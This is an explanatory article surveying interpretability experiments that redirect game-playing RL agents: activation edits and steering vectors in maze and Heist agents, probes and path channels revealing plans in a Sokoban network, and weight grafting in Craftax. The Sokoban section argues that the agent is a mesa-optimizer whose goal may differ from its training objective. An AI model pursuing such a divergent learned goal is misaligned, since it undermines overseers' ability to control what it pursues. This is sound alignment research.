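As expected, the cheese's location mattered only when the cheese-tracking channels were replaced. But replacing these channels disturbed the agent more than replacing others did, even when the cheese was in the same place. The team suspects they had picked unusually influential channels. The changes are small partly because most squares offer no real choice of route, so reversing the agent's decision at one fork barely affects the average.

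### Moving the target with one number

Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the location of the cheese. Mini and colleagues set one activation in the channel to +5.5 at a location they chose, then ran the rest of the network. Although the image still showed the cheese in its real location, the agent often ignored it and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation.

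To measure the effect, they calculated how probable each move on the direct route to the target was, and took the geometric mean:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

Here $s_i$ are the squares on the route, $a_i$ the moves that follow it and $t$ the number of moves. In 13-by-13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all possible targets. Editing all eleven channels, with a value of +1.0 in each, raised the average to 0.695. Editing seven of the channels gave an average between these two, according to a post by Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023) that announced the paper.

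These scores can be much higher than the agent's success rate. Suppose a route has ten moves, and the agent makes nine of them with a probability of 0.99 each but takes the correct turn at a fork with a probability of 0.05. It will follow the whole route less than 5% of the time, yet its score is 0.73. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese from the mazes for this measurement to reduce variance, so the scores show how strongly an edit attracts the agent when no cheese competes with it.

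Retargeting works best when the target is near the route from the start to the top-right corner, and becomes less reliable farther from it. In a comment on the original post, one of the researchers gave an off-the-cuff estimate that, in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would bring the agent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time. When the team swapped in activations from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead.

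Putting real cheese at the target attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find. This probably explains why editing one channel requires an exaggerated value, while a value of 1.0 is enough when all eleven are edited together. Even a perfect imitation of cheese would not draw the agent to every location, because the agent often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner.

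### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

The team also made steering vectors for the same layer. Unlike the vectors that failed to redirect the Craftax agent in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, these did not come from trained probes. The "cheese vector" is the difference between the layer's activations in two versions of a maze:

$$v_{\text{cheese}} = h(\text{maze with cheese}) - h(\text{same maze without cheese}),$$

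with the mouse at its starting square in both. The researchers then subtracted this vector from the activations $h$ at every step of the episode.

At the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives the activations for a maze without cheese by definition. A simplified example shows why it can also work elsewhere. Suppose a layer has only two activations, one for cheese at a certain place and one for the position of the mouse. At the start they are (0.6, 2) with cheese and (−0.2, 2) without, so the cheese vector is (0.8, 0). When the mouse has moved, the activations might be (0.6, 3). Subtracting the vector gives (−0.2, 3), which removes the cheese but keeps the mouse in its new position. The real network doesn't separate the two this neatly, so the team had to test whether the subtraction would work.

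Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03. The agent usually headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made its movements incoherent, so disrupting the network does not by itself explain the effect.

But adding the cheese vector did not make the agent seek cheese more strongly. A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Grietzer suggested that the vector acts on the network's perception, so that subtracting it hides the cheese at one location. On this account, adding it makes no difference because the network already detects the cheese there. In many mazes, the agent behaved after the subtraction just as if the maze had no cheese, though in a few it behaved differently.

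The "top-right vector" came from another of Grietzer's observations: the agent is more attracted to the top right when an open path leads all the way into the corner. Turner, who supervised the project, added such a path to a maze and took the difference:

$$v_{\text{top-right}} = h(\text{maze with a path to the corner}) - h(\text{original maze}).$$

(The formula in the paper subtracts in the opposite order, but the paper's illustration matches Turner's description.) Adding this vector made the agent more likely to go to the corner. In one maze, the agent normally stopped well below the corner but reached it with the vector added. The vector often worked in other mazes too, though one from a small maze could send the agent to the middle of a larger one. Subtracting the vector had almost no effect, and Turner could not explain why.

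The strength of the edit also matters. In Turner's example maze, adding half the vector had a minor effect and adding all of it had a strong one. Adding five times the vector did little more, but adding 20 times made the agent favor moving down or left almost everywhere. Combining the top-right vector with the cheese vector made the agent ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

Turner repeated the cheese-vector experiment on the other agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on essentially all the agents that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the effect was less clear in some. It did not work on the agent whose cheese had always been in the corner square itself, because that agent ignored cheese elsewhere and had no cheese-seeking to remove.

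### Belief or desire

In the comments on the original post, a reader asked why the team called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", when it might just encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. If someone moves the cheese, that belief should change first. Similarly, a person going to the kitchen for cake will go to the garage instead if someone convinces them that the cake is there, but they want cake in both cases.

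Turner replied that he would count changing where the agent thinks the cheese is as part of retargeting its motivation. By "motivation" he meant a part of the network's computation that draws the agent towards a place in the maze, which is the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. Any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that aren't motivations themselves, so we should expect to find components that "just" register a location. Grietzer argued more specifically that different cheese-tracking channels seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each channel might be the input to its own small cheese-seeking mechanism.

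The reader accepted that editing beliefs can redirect this agent but doubted that it would give much control over a more capable one. When an agent makes complicated plans, its beliefs don't correspond in any simple way to the kind of thing it does, so it would be hard to find a false belief that reliably made it put red balls in a blue basket, for example. Editing the part that encodes its values, if it has one, might give better control. Turner agreed about the limits of editing beliefs and said that controlling advanced AI this way was not his main reason for doing the research. He was more interested in how training produces motivations.

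Turner's definition is coherent, but what an edit can achieve depends on whether channel 55 encodes a belief or a goal. If it encodes a belief, an experimenter can use it to choose where the agent looks for cheese, but not to make the agent pursue anything else.

The team's own results favor the belief interpretation. The channels track the cheese even in parts of the maze where the agent usually ignores it. When the researchers swapped in activations from a maze with distant cheese, the agent usually acted as if the cheese were at that distant location and not worth the trip. If the channels stored the agent's destination, they should have switched to the corner when the agent did. Grietzer's interpretation of the cheese vector as hiding the cheese also supports the belief interpretation, as does the finding that adding the vector did not increase cheese-seeking.

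Another reader suggested subtracting the cheese vector at every layer. Subtracting it from the input image would erase the cheese. The first layer where the subtraction no longer worked could mark where the network stops interpreting the image and starts planning its moves, but the subtraction might also fail there because that layer encodes the cheese in a more complicated way.

A more decisive test would use a maze where cheese and a gem are both always visible, and a signal such as the floor color shows which one earns the reward. When the gem is the rewarded object, a channel that encodes a belief about the cheese should keep tracking the cheese, while one that encodes the target should switch to the gem. Researchers could then edit the channel to indicate cheese in an empty corner while the agent is heading for the gem. The agent should turn towards the corner if the channel encodes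 the target, but continue to the gem if it encodes a belief.

### Keys and a gem in shared channels

In work for a master's thesis, researchers at the University of Cape Town studied an agent with several objects to pursue. In the game Heist, the agent moves through a maze to reach a gem behind up to three locks. It must collect a key of the matching color for each lock, in the order blue, green, red. The researchers trained a network with five convolutional layers, a smaller version of the cheese agent's, for about 800 million steps, until it solved the game almost every time.

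They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each of the four arms. The agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it collected the blue key first in about 93% of runs. Like the key-collecting agent that Langosco and colleagues trained, it pursued a key it no longer needed.

The cheese agent had channels that followed its one object, but the Heist agent seems to use the same channels for all four of its objects. The researchers recorded its activations as it moved through a T-shaped maze, and at each step they swapped the object at the end of one arm while keeping everything else the same. As the agent moved, the average activation in each channel rose and fell in nearly the same way for every object, but at a different level for each. The correlations between objects averaged 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth. The different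 levels show that activation depends on the object, but not that it encodes a target, because objects may produce different activations simply by looking different.

The researchers also trained linear probes to predict which object the agent was currently after and which direction it would move in:

| Layer | Current object | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
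| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

They interpret this as two stages of processing. The convolutional layers identify the goal, and the fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer, compute how to reach it.

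The probes are weaker evidence for this than the percentages suggest. As in Craftax, the answer may be predictable from what is visible. The agent has to collect the keys in a fixed order, so the keys still in the maze show which object comes next. The network does make this information easier to read from the second layer than from the first, but that could be part of recognizing the objects.

The 20% result for the first layer is also odd, because several of its channels can each detect a blue key, a red key or the gem with over 90% accuracy, and a probe with access to all of them should do much better. The problem may lie in how the probe was fitted. Direction is no easier to read from the first fully connected layer than from the third convolutional layer, which doesn't fit a clean division into two stages.

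### Redirecting the Heist agent with a constant

The more striking result came from a very crude edit, which added the same constant to every activation in a layer. The researchers made this edit in the cross-shaped maze and recorded which object the agent collected first. The table shows some of the constants they tried.

| Layer | Constant added | Object | Collected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 4 | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
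| Convolutional 4 | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| Convolutional 4 | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Convolutional 2 | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| Convolutional 2 | +0.40 | Gem | 12% |

Editing the first layer worked best, making the agent go for the gem in up to 50% of runs, while editing later layers worked worst, with a rate of 3% for the fourth. The researchers also tried steering vectors for individual objects, like those used with the cheese agent, but these were much less effective than using a constant.

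They explain the effect by how activations change during a game. Parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero when it collects the object there. In one channel, the average activation rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive constant might therefore make the network respond as if it were later in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next.

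This accounts for the green key but not the red one. A larger positive constant should correspond to a still later stage and send the agent after the red key, but in the fourth layer that required a negative constant. The researchers are also unsure why this happens. Nobody can tell in advance which constant will send the agent to which object, so the researchers have to try many values.

### Blocking off parts of the maze

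The researchers got more predictable results by setting activations to zero for chosen parts of the maze. The agent no longer entered those parts, even though the corridors remained open. When the researchers zeroed the activations for three arms of the cross, the agent went to the remaining arm in every test.

They then shuffled the objects among the arms. The agent still avoided the areas with zeroed activations, whichever object was there. Zeroing only 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time. The negative activations therefore seem to mark places worth visiting rather than particular objects.

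This doesn't settle whether the edit changes a belief or a desire. When the agent collects a key, the key disappears from the maze and stops being worth pursuing, so either change could explain why the activations rise. The network may represent a place with zeroed activations as empty, which would make the edit similar to the cheese vector. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by leaving a key visible after it had served its purpose and checking whether the activations around it stayed negative.

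### An autoencoder check and abnormal activations

The network might have had a separate code for each object, spread over many channels, in which case the shared channels would be misleading. To check this, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the third and fourth convolutional layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at a time. It can sometimes separate codes that the original layer mixes together.

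The autoencoders did not produce separate features for the blue key, the green key and so on. Individual features still responded to several objects at different levels, much as the original channels did. The researchers conclude that the network itself encodes the objects this way. The agent played about as well with the rebuilt activations as with the originals, so the autoencoders lost little information. But an autoencoder can also rebuild activations accurately by largely copying the original channels, which would tend to preserve any mixture. The mixed features are therefore persuasive evidence for the researchers' conclusion only if they were sparse enough to rule out copying.

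Another experiment set one location in a single channel, or in a single autoencoder feature, to a chosen value. Different values could send the agent to different objects, but most of the values that worked were far above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researchers caution that such edits exploit structure in the network's weights and may not reproduce how it normally selects a target, and the same concern applies to these large values. The experiment that set activations to zero provides stronger evidence about how the network works because it kept them within their normal range.

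The caution also applies to the +5.5 edit in the cheese agent, because +5.5 is about nine times the normal value of channel 55 at the cheese. The eleven-channel edit is more convincing because it uses values much closer to normal and steers the agent better. Most of the Heist agent results come from one saved version of one network, and the role of individual channels shifted during training.

### What counts as retargeting here

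Both studies clearly changed what the agent pursued. The Heist experiment has the better figures because it counted which object the agent collected while all four were available. Subtracting the cheese vector had a large measured effect on the cheese agent, but it only removed one of the agent's two destinations. Setting an activation to +5.5 gave the agent a new destination, but this was scored in mazes without cheese, so the results don't show how often the agent would choose it over real cheese.

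The agents also kept much of their competence. The cheese agent still found its way around walls, and the Heist agent usually collected something, though it failed more often with the most extreme constants. But both tasks were easy, since the cheese agent only had to walk along corridors and the cross-shaped maze had no locks. A harder test would put the red key behind a green lock and try to retarget the agent to the red key. A well-retargeted agent would collect the green key first. If the constant merely makes the network act as if the green key were already gone, the agent might walk up to the lock and get stuck.

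Neither method lets an experimenter choose the target with complete freedom. The cheese agent can be directed to almost any square, but it often doesn't go to squares far from its usual route. Adding a constant to the Heist agent's activations only switches it between objects it already collected in training, and some of those are hard to select. Setting activations to zero can steer it away from any arm of the cross, but this controls only where the agent goes.

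Selecting a location works well in a maze because the whole maze is visible and the network's channels are laid out like a map. In Minecraft, an agent sent to find coal may have no coal in view, so there is no location on such a map to edit. The experimenter would need to find a representation of coal as a target that doesn't depend on where the coal is. Neither study found such a representation for cheese or keys.

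## Agents that plan internally

Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search requires an agent that works out how to reach its goal, using a process that would work equally well for other goals. Researchers redirected the maze agents without finding any such process. The best evidence that training by reward can produce such a process comes from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Researchers have found plans inside a Sokoban agent, changed them, and explained much of how the network builds them. However, these experiments changed how the agent reached its goal, but not the goal.

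### Sokoban and an agent that benefits from waiting

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

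The agent's network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has about 1.3 million weights and three layers, each with 32 channels laid out like the board. The layers are recurrent, so activations persist from one moment to the next. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. DRC is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no planning procedure and, unlike world-model agents, no separate model of the game.

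A recurrent neural network trained to play Sokoban behaves as if it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that making the agent wait for six steps at the start of a level raises its success rate by 4.7%. The agent also sometimes delays on its own by walking in a circle before it touches a box, although every step reduces its reward. The forced wait eliminated about 75% of these early circles. Agents trained with the option to stand still, for a smaller penalty than moving, replaced many of the circles with standing still.

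### A plan written on the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They trained a DRC agent and used linear probes to predict two things about every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode and, if so, from which direction it will arrive the next time.
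- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off the square later in the episode and, if so, in which direction the next such box will go.

The possible labels for a square are "up", "down", "left", "right" and "never". Suppose the agent is about to push a box two squares right and then two squares down onto a target. The box's starting square and the next square are labelled "right", the two after that are labelled "down", and the target is labelled "never". As the agent pushes the box, the labels on the squares behind it change to "never", unless another box will pass that way.

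Each probe received only one layer's 32 activations for the square it was classifying. Most squares have the label "never", so Bush and colleagues scored the probes with macro F1, which gives equal weight to rare and common labels. The probes did far better than baseline probes on the raw observation, whereas in Craftax the two kinds of probe had tied.

However, the main comparison used a weaker baseline than the one in Craftax. For each square, the baseline probes received only that square or the 3-by-3 patch around it, while the network's activations for the square can combine information from the whole board. The result shows that the network has computed something about each square's future, but it does not show how well a probe could predict the agent's moves from the full board.

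The predicted arrows usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Fragments grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels, the network first formed a short, blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target. The researchers compare the process to bidirectional search, which works from both ends of a problem at once. When they made the agent wait for five steps, the plan predicted its later behavior increasingly well over the 15 extra ticks.

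### Forcing the longer route

To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of the levels, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other half, it had to push the last box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers tried to make it take the long one by using the probes' vectors as steering vectors. They added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had passed that point. The network had to complete the rest of the long route itself.

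An edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates over 200 levels of each type, averaged over five sets of vectors. The random vectors were about as long as the real ones.

| Layer edited | Longer walk, probe vectors | Longer walk, random vectors | Longer push, probe vectors | Longer push, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
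| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random vectors varied widely from set to set, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points for the longer route. Arbitrarily disrupting the short route may therefore sometimes be enough to send the agent along the longer one. The probe vectors worked much more consistently, and the network's plan changed along with its behavior. Steering toward the longer route in the third layer is the most convincing case because random vectors almost never succeeded there.

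These levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on a DRC agent they had trained separately, using difficult levels from a standard collection. They adjusted the strength of each edit to the activations already there, raising the probe's score for the desired label to a level $\alpha$ and changing nothing if it was already that high:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\; \alpha - h\cdot p),$$

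where $p$ is the probe's vector. They also tried probes for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill. The second column gives each probe's F1 score for prediction.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
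| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For the direction of a box, "best case" means the researchers tried all three alternatives and counted a success if any of them worked without causing an obvious deadlock. The agent seems to plan mainly box movements and work out its own walking from them. Bush and colleagues got different results for walking, possibly because their levels left the agent a free choice between two paths.

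### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then examined the weights of the 2024 agent in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They found that the plan can be read without probes. Many of the network's 96 channels each represent a direction, and a high activation at a square means that the box or agent will leave that square in that direction. They call these "path channels" and count 59, including some that combine several directions.

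Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, while others cover later ones. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square. If the first box will go right and the second will go down, a long-term channel stores the "down" until the first box has passed, and then the "down" moves to a short-term channel.

The network builds a route in four stages, which overlap in time:

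1. The part of the network that processes the image activates path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Small grids of weights called plan extension kernels lengthen these fragments. An active "right" at one square activates "right" at the next square to its right. Other kernels work backward from the targets in the same way. The kernels that add turns are weaker, so routes continue straight where they can.
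3. Walls produce negative activations. The kernels carry these back along a blocked route and weaken it, which allows an alternative branch to develop.
4. Where two short-term directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested several of these claims by intervention. When they made the negative activations at a wall positive, the planned route ran straight through the wall. When they removed the connections through which two directions suppressed each other, both routes stayed active. Stopping the path channels from carrying information from one step to the next reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly selected path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

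A planner also needs a transition model, which specifies what each action will do. In this network, the extension kernels encode part of this model, such as the rule that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. The negative activations encode the rule that boxes can't enter walls. Nobody trained the network to predict the next state of the board, so it learned these rules because they helped it earn reward.

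The account also explains why the agent could solve winding levels of up to 15 by 15 squares but none larger. Its activations faded as the route grew longer. To run the agent on large boards, the researchers had to replace the network's final part, which accepts only one board size. Multiplying the weights that update the recurrent state by 1.2 kept the activations going for longer, and the agent solved levels of up to 25 by 25. Larger factors could make the plan unstable.

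Four other DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels. But the explanation doesn't cover how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving the agent one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### A value function that ignores length

To choose between plans, an agent has to compare them. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels also act as a kind of value function, an estimate of how much reward each action will lead to. Positive activation spreads along the route from targets and negative activation from obstacles, and the agent chooses the direction with the higher activation.

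The path channels resemble a value function only to a limited extent. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a proper value function would give a long route a lower value than a short one, but the path channels don't. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because routes extend a few squares at a time, so the shorter one tends to connect first.

The researchers demonstrated this in a level with a route of 13 squares on the left and one of 7 on the right. They wrote both routes into the network's starting activations, leaving a gap of two squares between each route and the target. The network chose the longer route because it had a straight run to the target, and straight extension produces higher activations. When they widened the longer route's gap to three squares, the network chose the shorter one. In ordinary levels, a preference for whichever route connects first looks the same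 as a preference for short routes.

### Is the agent an optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the DRC agent is a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that carries out its own optimization, possibly for a goal that differs from the training objective. The 2025 paper presents the agent as proof that such systems exist. The agent has a plan, a partial model of the game and a way of choosing between routes, and its preference for early completion differs slightly from the reward. The conference slides *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, more cautiously describe its way of choosing between routes as "sort of a value function".

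The 2024 paper from the same group had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, though with low confidence. It defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value, and concluded that the agent probably doesn't do this. The researchers failed to find a representation of each plan's value. The time the agent needed for a level was also only weakly related to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine.

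The later findings answer part of this objection, because they show that the network represents competing routes at the same time and has a mechanism that selects one. But they don't reveal any component that estimates how good a complete plan is. In one level described in the 2024 paper, the agent kept trying to put two boxes on the same target, which would be surprising if it checked whether its whole plan solved the puzzle.

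An agent can search for a route without estimating how long each route is. Breadth-first search, a standard method for solving mazes, extends all routes one step at a time and stops when one reaches the exit. It finds the shortest route without assigning values to any of them. By this comparison, it is reasonable to say that the DRC agent searches for a route from box to target.

But Wentworth's proposal also needs a goal that can be changed separately from the search. A programmer can give breadth-first search a new destination by changing its input. In the DRC agent, the goal seems to be built into the weights that start and end routes at target squares. The researchers have not identified a separate place that holds the goal, so it isn't clear what someone would overwrite to retarget the agent.

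### A new plan for the same goal

A plan is a sequence of future actions, and a goal is the outcome those actions are meant to bring about. The experiments with longer routes changed only the plan. In every successful trial, the agent took a detour and still put all the boxes on targets. These experiments therefore fail the first test of retargeting, which requires the agent to pursue a different outcome.

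The goal also seemed to limit which edits worked. In the 2024 experiments, editing a box's direction seemed to work only when this wouldn't cause an obvious deadlock. When the researchers stopped editing, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

Retargeting is useful only if the agent can work out for itself how to reach the new goal. An experimenter who dictated every push could perhaps move a box anywhere on the board, but the experimenter would then be doing the planning.

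The edits to the next target came closest to changing a destination, but they worked only 4.6% of the time on average. Even a successful edit would only have switched the agent between targets it already had to fill. The low success rate is also hard to interpret because the probe was inaccurate and the edits affected only one square, leaving the rest of the network's plan directed at the old target.

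A better experiment would be hard to run in Sokoban because every level has the same goal. The network doesn't need a signal for which goal to pursue, and researchers can't compare different goals to learn what such a signal would look like. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* calls retargeting infeasible in this environment. Eight of the network's channels mainly track targets and other objects, so researchers could try moving a target in its internal map. The agent might then push a box to an empty square. But as with the cheese-tracking channels, this could give the agent a false belief about where the target is rather than a new goal.

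A modified Sokoban could have red and blue targets, with a signal at the start of each level showing which color counts. The rules for moving boxes would be the same for both colors, so a network could use the same extension kernels and start its backward routes from different squares. Researchers could then change the internal signal from red to blue and see whether the agent made a complete new plan. If it also did this for a third color that had never earned reward, the search would be close to what Wentworth had in mind.

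Recognizing a goal inside a network is a separate research problem. In the talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on all three Sokoban papers, describes building small models that contain known rewards to test whether interpretability probes can recover them. He hopes to apply the successful probes to more realistic models.

### Why the Craftax agent may not need a planner

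Craftax has more varied outcomes than Sokoban, but Bush found no long-range planning in his Craftax agent that could be retargeted. The Craftax and Sokoban agents differed in network design as well as game, so either difference could explain this result.

Some evidence suggests that the game itself leads networks to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a ResNet, a convolutional network without memory, on Sokoban. A probe on its activations predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as high as for the DRC agent. The ResNet had to compute its plan from scratch at every step, and the plan improved from one layer to the next. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a ResNet, and in a DRC agent that played Mini PacMan, a small maze game. Planning therefore isn't unique to one network design or to Sokoban, although all these networks process the board with convolutions,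 which suit plans made of neighboring squares.

Sokoban also gives an agent more reason to plan than Craftax does. The training set contained 900,000 levels, and a route that solves one will rarely solve another. The agent has to work out each solution before it makes a push it can't undo. In Craftax, the prerequisites stay the same when the map changes, so an agent can learn their order once and choose its next step based on its inventory. Most mistakes in Craftax only delay the agent, though some kill it.

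Training Bush's transformer on Sokoban and a DRC agent on Craftax would help separate the two explanations. Another option is to shuffle Craftax's crafting recipes in every episode and show them to the agent at the start. The agent then couldn't memorize the order of the steps, and it would have many different outcomes to pursue.

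## Redirecting an agent by changing its weights

The usual way to change what an agent pursues is to train it further on a new reward. This changes the weights and doesn't require knowing beforehand where the network stores its goals. Results can vary widely. In Craftax, changing a tiny share of an agent's weights was enough to redirect it. In Minecraft, VPT adapted to one new reward but made no progress on another that seemed closer to its existing skills.

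### Grafting weights in Craftax

After steering vectors failed to redirect his Craftax agent, Bush tried changing its weights. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* traces the idea to research on language models. In 2023, Panigrahi and colleagues found that copying a small subset of weights from a fine-tuned model into the original recovers much of the benefit of fine-tuning. Bush thought a game agent might have "goal weights", which compute how good each action is for a particular goal, even if its activations never represent that goal.

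The experiment had four steps.

1. Bush trained a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, for example one given only for killing cows. This was a twentieth of the agent's original training. A heavy penalty on changes to the weights kept the copy close to the original.
2. He ranked the weights by how much they had changed.
3. He copied only the most-changed weights into the original agent and left the rest as they were.
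4. He measured the agent's average return under the new reward over 1,000 episodes, then repeated this with larger and smaller fractions of the weights.

He did this for 12 different rewards:

| What the new reward was for | What the agent needs first |
|---|---|
| Killing cows, snails, zombies or skeletons (four rewards) | Nothing, though weapons help |
| Gathering wood | Nothing |
| Gathering stone | A wooden pickaxe |
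| Gathering coal or iron (two rewards) | A stone pickaxe |
| Making torches | Wood, coal and a crafting table |
| Making arrows | Wood, stone and a crafting table |
| Placing stone on water or lava (two rewards) | Stone, and a way to reach water or lava |

Most of these tasks are achievements in the ordinary game. The exceptions are placing stone on water and on lava, which help the agent get around. Bush chose tasks that the agent might plausibly have learned to pursue already.

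Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the fine-tuned agent's 5 million weights (0.01% to 1%) into the original agent made it perform as well on the new reward as the fine-tuned agent. For comparison, a single unit connected to every number in the agent's observation would have 8,268 weights. *Searching for Goals*, the version of the write-up on Bush's own site, describes one of the redirected agents as building bridges across water.

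This is much better than the result with steering vectors. The agent also kept at least some of its competence, since it can't gather iron without first making a stone pickaxe. However, a high return shows only that the agent does more of the newly rewarded task, not how much of its old behavior remains.

### Why so few weights are enough

The penalty on weight changes partly explains the small numbers. If $\theta^0$ stands for the original weights and $J_{\text{new}}$ for the expected return under the new reward, a penalty on absolute changes gives an objective of the form

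$$J_{\text{new}}(\theta) - \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i - \theta_i^0|.$$

Every unit of change incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so training changes a weight only if this raises the return by more than $\lambda$ per unit. Most weights don't meet this condition and stay the same. A penalty on squared changes would barely penalize very small changes, so training would spread the adjustment over many weights. Bush's method is therefore designed to find a small set of weights that is sufficient to redirect the agent. It doesn't show that the agent's ordinary training stored each goal in a small set.

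Reinforcement learning can also produce concentrated changes without such a penalty, at least in language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten models before and after this training and found that it had changed only about 5% to 30% of their weights, spread over nearly all layers. When they repeated the training with all other weights frozen, they got almost the same model. They attribute the small share of changed weights mainly to training on text close to what the model would already produce, which requires little adjustment.

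A game agent learning from its own play is in a similar position. Bush's agent already knew how to find cows and fight, so the new reward only had to make it do these things more often. But his sets of weights were far smaller than those for the language models, and the penalty probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Comparing the overlap with chance

Bush then compared the 25,000 most-changed weights for each pair of rewards and found notable overlap, especially between tasks that need similar skills. Hunting zombies and hunting skeletons, for example, both involve exploring, fighting and staying alive. He also repeated the fine-tuning for each reward five times, with different random seeds for the game, and found that many of the same weights were among the most changed in all five runs.

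To see how much overlap would occur by chance, suppose that $m$ sets of $k$ weights are drawn at random from $N$ weights. The expected number that all the sets share is

$$N\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^m.$$

With $N$ at 5 million and $k$ at 25,000, two sets would share about 125 weights by chance, or 0.5% of each set, and five sets would share about 0.00002. Bush takes the overlap he found as evidence that at least some of these weights correspond to the rewarded task.

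Random selection is an easy baseline to beat, though, because some weights may change a lot under any reward. Suppose only 50,000 of the weights ever change much, and each run's set is a random half of them. Two sets would then share about 12,500 weights, and five would share about 1,560. Both overlaps are far larger than random selection from all the weights would produce, yet none of the shared weights would be related to a particular goal.

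Mukherjee and colleagues found signs of such a general tendency in language models. When two runs differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights changed in one run had also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. When the seed, training data and algorithm all differed, the shared weights made up 59% of those changed in one run and 33% of those changed in the other, compared with 23% and 13% expected by chance. The two percentages differ because the runs changed different numbers of weights.

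A better test would check whether two runs with the same reward overlap more than two runs with different rewards. Bush's two measures aren't directly comparable, because he compared runs with different rewards in pairs, but for runs with the same reward he counted only the weights common to all five. If any two runs shared 70% of their weights independently of the others, all five would share only about 24%. All the runs also started from the same trained agent, so the overlap doesn't show that another agent would use the same weights for the same task.

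### Weights for goals or stronger reflexes

Bush also grafted the weights for two rewards into the agent at once, averaging the values of any weight that appeared in both sets. For the most part, the agent then pursued both goals and kept much of the improvement that each graft produced on its own.

These results have two interpretations. One is that the agent evaluates actions in relation to goals, and grafting the "coal" weights makes coal count for more in its decisions. The other is that the agent has many learned reactions, such as mining coal when it is nearby, and the graft strengthens one of them.

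Two grafts can be combined successfully, which fits both interpretations but is evidence against a single internal slot that holds one target at a time. If each graft wrote a different target into the same slot, they should interfere with each other. Separate reactions can easily coexist, because a cow triggers one and coal triggers the other.

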